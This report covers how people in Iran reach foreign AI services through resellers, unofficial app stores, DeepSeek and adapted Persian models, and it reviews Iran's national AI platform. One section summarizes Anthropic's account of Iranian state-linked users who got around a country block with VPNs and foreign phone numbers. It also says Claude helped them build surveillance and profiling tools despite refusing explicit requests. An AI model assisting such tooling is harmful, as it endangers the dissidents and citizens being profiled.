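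An Iranian reseller buys access to a foreign model through an account or company abroad, takes payment in rials and passes customers' requests through its own servers. Customers need no foreign card or phone number, and no VPN as long as the state tolerates the reseller's site. The reseller needs a working foreign connection, so an internet shutdown stops the service. The model's provider can also close the reseller's account without warning.

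Privacy is the larger concern with resellers. When someone uses ChatGPT through a VPN, the connection to OpenAI is normally encrypted, so the VPN operator can't read the conversation. But a reseller that relays requests can read and store every question and answer, and if it operates in Iran, the authorities can demand its records. Customers also can't easily check that the answers come from the advertised model and not a cheaper one.

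### Unofficial iPhone app stores

iPhone users face another barrier because Apple does not let residents of Iran open accounts for its App Store. Khanlari and Rahmati (2026), in *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit*, studied three large Iranian stores that fill the gap. They collected 1,767 apps between April 14 and October 1, 2025, and compared many of them with Apple's official versions. The collection included 510 apps, most of them Iranian, that Apple's store did not offer, 308 that Apple's store sold for money and 159 "cracked" apps, which someone had altered to unlock paid features.

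The stores are popular and cheap. The two that publish download counts reported more than 38 million downloads in total, 2.4 million of them during the study. Three months' membership cost between 2.97 million and 5.39 million rials, or about $2 to $3.60 at the exchange rate in the paper. Customers need an Iranian telephone number, payment method and internet address, whereas foreign AI providers require non-Iranian ones.

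The operators install apps outside Apple's store by misusing certificates that Apple issues to developers for testing or to companies for internal apps. Apple often detects this and revokes the certificates. The apps then stop working, and users may lose any data stored only on the phone.

Tampering is common. Khanlari and Rahmati found traces of known cracking or piracy tools in 360 of the 530 apps whose files they compared. In 186 apps they found Cydia Substrate, which can change how an app behaves while it runs and could capture passwords, though they did not show that anyone had used it to steal them. Many apps were also out of date. Of those that one store did not update during the study, more than half were over 13 months behind Apple's version.

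The study covers all kinds of apps, so it shows the risks of this route but not how many people use it for AI. An unofficial store only gets past Apple's account rules, so a chatbot app installed this way still connects to the provider from an Iranian address and still needs an account. Cracking the app would probably not unlock a paid chatbot, because the model runs on the provider's servers, which can check whether the user has paid.

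### Chinese services and downloadable models

Iranians can avoid many of these problems by using a Chinese service. One Chinese company, DeepSeek, offers a free chatbot and lets anyone download its models under a permissive license. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) names Iran among the five countries where DeepSeek's adoption was strongest, along with China, Russia, Cuba and Belarus. It attributes this to the free service, the open license and restrictions on American competitors.

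Even so, DeepSeek did not dominate in Iran. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) puts its estimated market share there at about 25 percent, compared with 43 percent in Russia and 89 percent in China. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the AI use that Microsoft detected in Iran went to other services. Some of these may well have been American, though the figure alone can't establish that. Restrictions on American services may not explain all of DeepSeek's success, since in many places where it was popular, it was also the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones.

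A free Chinese chatbot requires no dollar payment and does not depend on an American company's list of supported countries. Iranian filtering and shutdowns can still block it, and the user's conversations go to a company in China.

Once downloaded, a model that runs on the user's own computer works without a foreign connection, an account or a subscription, and the user's questions can stay on the machine. It was therefore one of the few kinds of foreign AI that could keep working through the 2026 shutdowns. But the user needs a good enough connection to download it, and the more capable models need expensive hardware. A tampered copy from an unofficial source could also carry malware. Iranian developers have used downloadable foreign models as a base for their own.

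### What access costs

Iran International's *Iran’s internet curbs choke AI startup opportunities* (2026) summarizes a report by the Tehran newspaper Shargh on the cost of connecting during the wartime blackout. The report appeared on May 25, the day before the public connection returned. Large packages of the kind sold as Internet Pro cost more than 20 million rials, or about $12. The minimum wage was just over $90 a month, so one package would have taken about 13 percent of a minimum-wage worker's monthly pay.

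Adding a ChatGPT Plus subscription at its 2023 launch price of $20 a month would have brought the total to $32, a little over a third of the minimum wage. This assumes one package a month and excludes any reseller's fee or the cost of a foreign card. Minimum-wage workers were not typical Internet Pro customers, but the example helps explain the appeal of free services and shared accounts.

The Iranian state's restrictions created the demand for a premium connection, while the provider set the subscription price. Sanctions make the subscription harder to pay for, and the end of the blackout did not change that.

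Shargh also reported that developers could no longer rely on AI coding assistants, which it said can speed up software production by as much as 50 percent. It put the losses of internet-dependent businesses at $30 million to $40 million a day. That range covers the whole disruption, which also deprived companies of search traffic, online advertising and ordinary connections. Shargh did not estimate how much of the loss came from losing access to AI tools.

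The report also put direct losses over 60 days at more than 3,000 trillion rials, which it converted to roughly $4 billion. At the exchange rate implied by the report's package price, that sum is about $1.8 billion. The lower figure is more plausible because the daily estimates give $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion over the same period.

### State-linked users of Claude

Iranian state bodies have used the same foreign services. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Iran's military and cyber apparatus was increasingly using ChatGPT and Gemini for cyber operations, intelligence gathering and military research, according to Iran International's *Iran’s military increasingly turns to ChatGPT and other AI tools* (2026). In September Anthropic gave a more detailed account of how Claude was used in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

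Three of the accounts belonged to people working in or for Iranian propaganda institutions, including the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization. They used Claude to plan influence campaigns, build false personas and rewrite official material so that it seemed to come from independent voices. Anthropic says they got around its block on Iran with VPNs and foreign phone numbers.

Another 16 accounts belonged to two units that Anthropic linked, with high confidence, to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build an interface for "Arman," a surveillance system whose files include a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. It also used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, built a browser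 extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users.

Anthropic also describes two actors that it links to Iran but not to a named institution. One profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The other compiled public information to help target US naval forces. It used the same account to design parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined license-plate recognition with interception of mobile-phone identifiers.

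The country block did not keep these users out. Claude refused the two security units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it helped with many of the surveillance tools. Anthropic eventually investigated the accounts and banned them. The propaganda teams had made this easier by repeatedly naming their institutions, locations and roles to Claude.

The cases don't show that the block is useless. Anthropic can report only the operations it found, so its account doesn't show how many state users the block discouraged or how many remain undetected. The company also cited its supported-regions policy as one reason for banning the 16 accounts.

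They do suggest that the block is a weak defense against organizations with staff, money and a reason to keep trying. These organizations can replace a lost account, while a student who has paid for a foreign number may not be able to afford another. The block probably stops more people like that student than organizations, although neither Anthropic's report nor the studies of use count those who gave up.

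## Official statements and the record of Iranian models

Iranian officials want the country to have advanced AI but disagree about the obstacles. Some blame American sanctions, others warn against depending on foreigners, and a few blame Iran's own filtering. The government has been promising Iranian alternatives since 2021.

### Blaming the United States

Deputy Communications Minister Behzad Akbari made the most direct accusation, claiming that the United States denies Iranians about 30 percent of the internet's main sites and services. According to the October 2026 Fars report carried by Gooya News, the figure covers AI models, graphics tools, drivers, training tools, cloud services and programming tools. Fars did not give the date or occasion of the remark. It added that sanctions had recently extended to SSL certificates, which let a browser confirm a website's identity, and that this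 had disrupted banking.

Akbari is right that American companies shut Iranians out of the main AI services. But the accusation attributes every company's decision to the US government, though US law may well permit some of these services. It also omits Iran's filter, which runs on networks that Akbari's ministry oversees.

On April 7, 2026, Masoud Tajrishi, president of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, spoke at the site of an airstrike on the campus. According to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*, he said that no country would share AI know-how with Iran, because of US sanctions and the wish to keep a competitive advantage, so all the university's research was domestic. That may be true of formal cooperation but not of the field as a whole, since Iranian developers have built on models that the American company Meta published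 for download.

### Security and sovereignty

Hossein Simaee Sarraf, Iran's science minister, warned of an "invisible dictatorship" at a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Riyadh on September 16, 2026. HispanTV's *Irán alerta sobre una "dictadura invisible" impulsada por la IA* (2026), from Iran's Spanish-language state broadcaster, shows that he was talking about surveillance, not foreign chatbots. He said that closer scrutiny of governments was desirable, but that monitoring the behavior, relationships and intentions of ordinary citizens could create such a dictatorship. He also spoke of AI that selects people as missile targets, and asked whether developers should answer for how others use their systems. Press TV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of 'invisible dictatorship'* (2026), from the state's English-language channel, stresses the military side of his remarks.

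The speech is therefore poor evidence that the government wants to keep Iranians away from ChatGPT. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Iranian security units used Claude to build tools for profiling Iranian citizens.

Ali Khamenei, the late Supreme Leader, made a clearer argument about sovereignty. Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by an American threat-intelligence company, reports that in August 2024 Khamenei urged Iran to "master" the deep layers of AI. He warned that a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, might one day regulate the technology. On this view, a country that only uses other people's AI can lose access to it when the rules change. The providers' country lists support this argument to some extent.

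Khamenei's successor has continued to press for wider use of AI. *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security*, published in The National on October 9, 2026, dates the faster push to bring AI into Iran's defense systems to the 2024 confrontation with Israel.

Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, has based a program on the sovereignty argument. At the unveiling of a national AI platform in March 2025, he said it would let Iranians use domestic algorithms "without relying on foreign APIs," according to *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*, from CISTC, his office's international cooperation center. State practice has been less strict. If Fars is right, the Communications Ministry was helping people reach ChatGPT until October 2026. Iran International, citing the Financial Times, reported that Iranian-linked hackers were using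 foreign AI to write malicious code and improve phishing messages.

### Officials who criticize filtering

First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref argued in early September 2026 that restricting the internet does not work. Vesti.az, citing the Iranian news agency Tasnim, reports that he said filtering drives people to VPNs, and mass use of VPNs weakens the state's control over online security. He said Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars. Aref criticized filtering as a method, but he also insisted that Iran must be able to defend its sovereignty in cyberspace.

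Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, had gone further in May, during the wartime blackout. *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* reports that he rejected the government's main justifications. He said that some of the worst cyberattacks on Iran had come during shutdowns, and that cutting the internet had not prevented the assassination of scores of officials. On public morale, he thought that long isolation and privileged access for a few had done more psychological harm than foreign content could.

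Akbari and Aref can both be right, because the American and Iranian barriers overlap. The sharper conflict is over security, which the state gave as a reason for the blackout, while Aref and Sarafraz cite it as a reason against such restrictions. Neither man was speaking for the Supreme Council of Cyberspace as a body.

According to Recorded Future, 43 contributors to a March 2024 special issue of an Iranian science policy journal also disagreed about whether to restrict ChatGPT or legalize it.

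### From the 2021 directive to the National AI Organization

In November 2021, Khamenei called for Iran to become one of the world's top ten countries in AI. Officials then studied the strategies of 23 countries and wrote a roadmap for reaching that goal by 2032. According to Recorded Future, the roadmap's targets include $8 billion of investment, a 12 percent share of GDP for AI and 600,000 trained experts. Some other targets, such as "use of 45 percent of AI in industries," are too vague to check.

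Responsibility for AI has shifted between bodies. President Ebrahim Raisi ordered the creation of a steering committee and a national AI center in December 2023. In June 2024, the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution approved a National AI Organization after reviewing its statutes and 18,000 supporting documents for signs of Western influence. The council answers only to the Supreme Leader and enforces ideological standards in higher education. The organization opened in July under the president's supervision. Raisi's successor, Masoud Pezeshkian, made Aref its chairman and Afshin its secretary.

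In December 2024 the cabinet was still drafting the National AI Organization's charter, and three months later Tasnim suggested that the government might dissolve the organization. The Communications Ministry, the National Cyberspace Center and a commission with members from the armed forces and the Intelligence Ministry also have a role in AI policy. Recorded Future concludes that this division of power has probably held back a coherent strategy. The organization's first eight months support that conclusion, but they do not show how much faster a single agency would have moved.

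Iran has also looked abroad for partners. In July 2026 it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, according to Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Membership could eventually bring training or computing power, but joining doesn't show that Iran has received either.

Officials measure progress mainly by rankings. In June 2026 Afshin put Iran among the top 12 to 14 countries in AI "knowledge creation" (Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026)), which most likely refers to research papers. Iran does worse on broader measures. Recorded Future notes that the consultancy Oxford Insights ranked it 91st of 193 countries for government AI readiness in 2024, and that Stanford University's comparison of 36 leading AI countries did not include Iran. These results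 do not contradict the officials' ranking, because a country can publish many AI papers without offering its citizens a good chatbot.

### The national platform

Afshin unveiled the platform at a conference center in Tehran in March 2025, in the last days of the Iranian year 1403. A team of about 100 people had developed it. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads the Advanced Information and Communication Technology Research Institute at Sharif University, was one of the people who represented it publicly. The platform is meant to give companies and researchers models and computing power to build their own products with, as foreign providers do through their APIs.

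Official descriptions of the Iranian national AI platform's origins differ. CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements* describes it as developed entirely with indigenous technologies. In CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, however, Afshin describes a strategy of localizing successful global models. Both could be true if Iranians wrote the software around foreign models, but the platform would then be less independent than the first description implies.

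Officials planned three months of tests, then a trial version in September 2025. CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform* reports that Afshin promised full access for academics, researchers and the public by March 2026. At the unveiling, a year before that deadline, Afshin said that students in remote villages and researchers in Tehran would have equal access "from today." The Tehran newspaper Farhikhtegan (2025) reviewed the reactions of Iranian specialists and concluded that the country still had a long way to go.

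In Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, evidently from the summer of 2025, Afshin said the state had bought the equipment for a national cluster of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. All of them were due online by late September, with perhaps "a slight delay due to the country's circumstances." Afshin did not give the number or type of chips, so it's impossible to estimate how large a model they could train.

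Early versions of assistants for government ministers came first, in August 2025. Several universities had built competing assistants, and Farhikhtegan declared the University of Tehran the winner. Farhikhtegan also described Tusa, which Khajeh Nasir University designed for the Energy Ministry. Tusa uses 800 laws and 10,000 ministry documents to answer questions in Persian or English, including informally worded ones. A general assistant for the public was to follow. CISTC's *Iran to launch stable version of national AI Assistant by mid-March* quotes Afshin's hope for a "stable and practical version" by the end of the Iranian year.

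War began before that year ended. On April 6, 2026, an airstrike hit the information technology center at Sharif University. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) reported that the strike destroyed servers and decades of research data. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) adds that the data center supported the national AI platform. Tajrishi told Al Jazeera that the university had spent two years training AI models in Persian and served hundreds of companies. The strike was a serious setback, but it came more than two weeks after the March deadline, so it can't explain a failure to meet that deadline, though the preceding weeks of war might.

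It remains unclear what the public can use. African Times' undated *Iran Launches National AI Assistant to Accelerate Scientific Research* describes a pilot that researchers could test. The assistant extracts structured data from scientific texts and allocates computing power to research projects. Full deployment was to wait until the infrastructure was ready. There is no good public evidence that a finished national platform or general assistant was in wide use by late 2026. Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (December 2, 2026) shows the president still calling for practical use.

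### How Iranian models are built

The better-documented Iranian models came from smaller teams, which adapted foreign models instead of training new ones. In early 2024, researchers at the University of Tehran released PersianMind, which is based on Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 was weak in Persian, partly because it split Persian words into many small pieces, called tokens, each of which took time to process. The researchers added 10,000 Persian tokens to its vocabulary so that it could process common words and word parts in fewer steps, then trained it further on nearly 2 billion tokens of Persian text.

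Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. The Persian stage used roughly a thousandth as much text and very roughly a thousandth of the computing power, so adaptation suits a country short of chips. Most of the model's general knowledge and reasoning ability still comes from Meta's training.

The Tehran company Part AI took a similar approach with Dorna. It built the first version, also from 2024, by training Meta's Llama 3 Instruct further on Persian data. That version has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download Dorna or PersianMind, and models of this size can run on a single good graphics card.

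Some Iranian models have the narrower job of helping a chatbot find the right documents before it answers. *Advancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Persian* (Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Shalchian and colleagues, 2026) presents two of them. MatinaRoberta was trained to predict words hidden from Persian sentences. MatinaSRoberta turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can match a question to relevant passages. A ministry assistant such as Tusa would need a component of this kind to search thousands of documents, although Farhikhtegan does not describe Tusa's internal design.

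Other products presented as Iranian rely mainly on foreign models. In February 2025 the Iranian news agency ANA reported that a local company had "succeeded in developing" an AI assistant based on ChatGPT, with the company's own prompts added (*Iranian Firm Develops AI Assistant App to Increase Productivity, Access Accurate Info*, 2025). Such a product may be useful, but it depends on OpenAI as much as a reseller does.

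### Comparison with foreign models

PersianMind's developers reported that it performed comparably to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in Persian. That was a respectable result for a small university team in 2024. The comparison is of little use in late 2026, because the leading foreign services are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and models the size of PersianMind or Dorna are well behind them on most tasks.

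Persian tests have also become broader. For *MELAC*, Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues created 19 sets of questions to test 41 models on subjects such as Iranian law, Persian grammar, idioms and university entrance exams. They argue that most language models learn mainly from European and American material and often know little about other cultures. A translated English test would miss this weakness, because a model can write fluent Persian and still misread a proverb or apply the wrong country's law.

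Iranian developers have their best chance on questions like these, but a high score from an adapted model would not show how much the Iranian training had contributed. To find out, a tester would have to give the same questions to the original Llama model, the Iranian adaptation and a current foreign service. Comparing the first two would measure the value of the Persian training, and comparing the last two would show what a user gives up by choosing the domestic model. Official announcements about the national platform include no such comparison.

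### Chips, money and people

Sanctions make advanced chips expensive and their supply uncertain, and the Treasury's move against Iran's technology sector in August 2026 added to the risk for suppliers. Funding is also short. Recorded Future found conflicting budget figures. One was 50 trillion rials (then about $100 million) for the year to March 2025. In January 2025 Iran's National Development Fund agreed to provide $15.6 million for AI projects and lend another $100 million. The two sums total less than 1.5 percent of the roadmap's $8 billion. Recorded Future puts the AI budgets of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia at about $1.2 billion and $2 billion.

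The fall of the rial makes this worse because the chips are imported. At the exchange rate implied by Shargh's report on internet prices in May 2026, 50 trillion rials would be worth about $30 million.

Emigration threatens the supply of specialists. Afshin has said that people will stay if they can get the training they need at home, and announced free AI courses for about 2 million students in 2025. But students see other reasons to leave, and short courses do little for specialists who fear being accused of helping an enemy. After the Sharif strike, student groups condemned the attack in a letter but also blamed the Iranian establishment, adding that "minds that leave do not return." Fars had just accused Ali Sharifi Zarchi, a former Sharif professor who circulated the letter, of leaking the bombed center's coordinates. Fars offered no evidence, and Sharifi Zarchi pointed out that Google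 Maps showed the building.

Persian presents a smaller technical problem. There is much less Persian text online than English, and Bourbour Hosseinbeigi and colleagues point to the language's complicated word forms and flexible sentence structure. Spelling also varies. For example, the verb *miravam*, "I go," can be written as one word, as two, or as two parts joined by an invisible half-space, and a program that treats these as different words will miss relevant documents.

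Political control may limit what a state-backed chatbot can answer. The body that checked the National AI Organization's papers for Western influence is unlikely to tolerate a public assistant that freely criticizes the Islamic Republic. Downloaded models are harder to police because users can run them privately and modify them.

Relying on foreign weights, the files that contain a trained model, is less dangerous than relying on a foreign service, because Meta can't switch off a copy of Llama that is already in Tehran. But Iranian developers still need foreign companies to keep publishing better models. If a company stopped, they would have to improve its old models with their own limited chips.

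### What domestic models can offer

The best argument for domestic models is that they can work during a shutdown. Iran's internal network kept running throughout the wartime blackout of 2026, so a chatbot on an Iranian server could have stayed available while foreign services and their resellers were cut off. Domestic hosting is still not completely reliable, since the authorities disrupted the internal network as well in January, and the Sharif strike showed the danger of concentrating equipment in one building. Keeping copies of a model on many servers and personal computers would be safer.

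A small, free domestic model that handles Persian properly may be enough for someone who wants to summarize a letter or search regulations, even if it doesn't match the best foreign models. Professional programmers and students of advanced mathematics lose much more by giving up the foreign services.

Keeping data in Iran is an advantage for a ministry, which has good reason not to send internal documents to an American company. It can be a drawback for a journalist or dissident, because a chatbot hosted in Iran carries the same privacy risk as an Iranian reseller.
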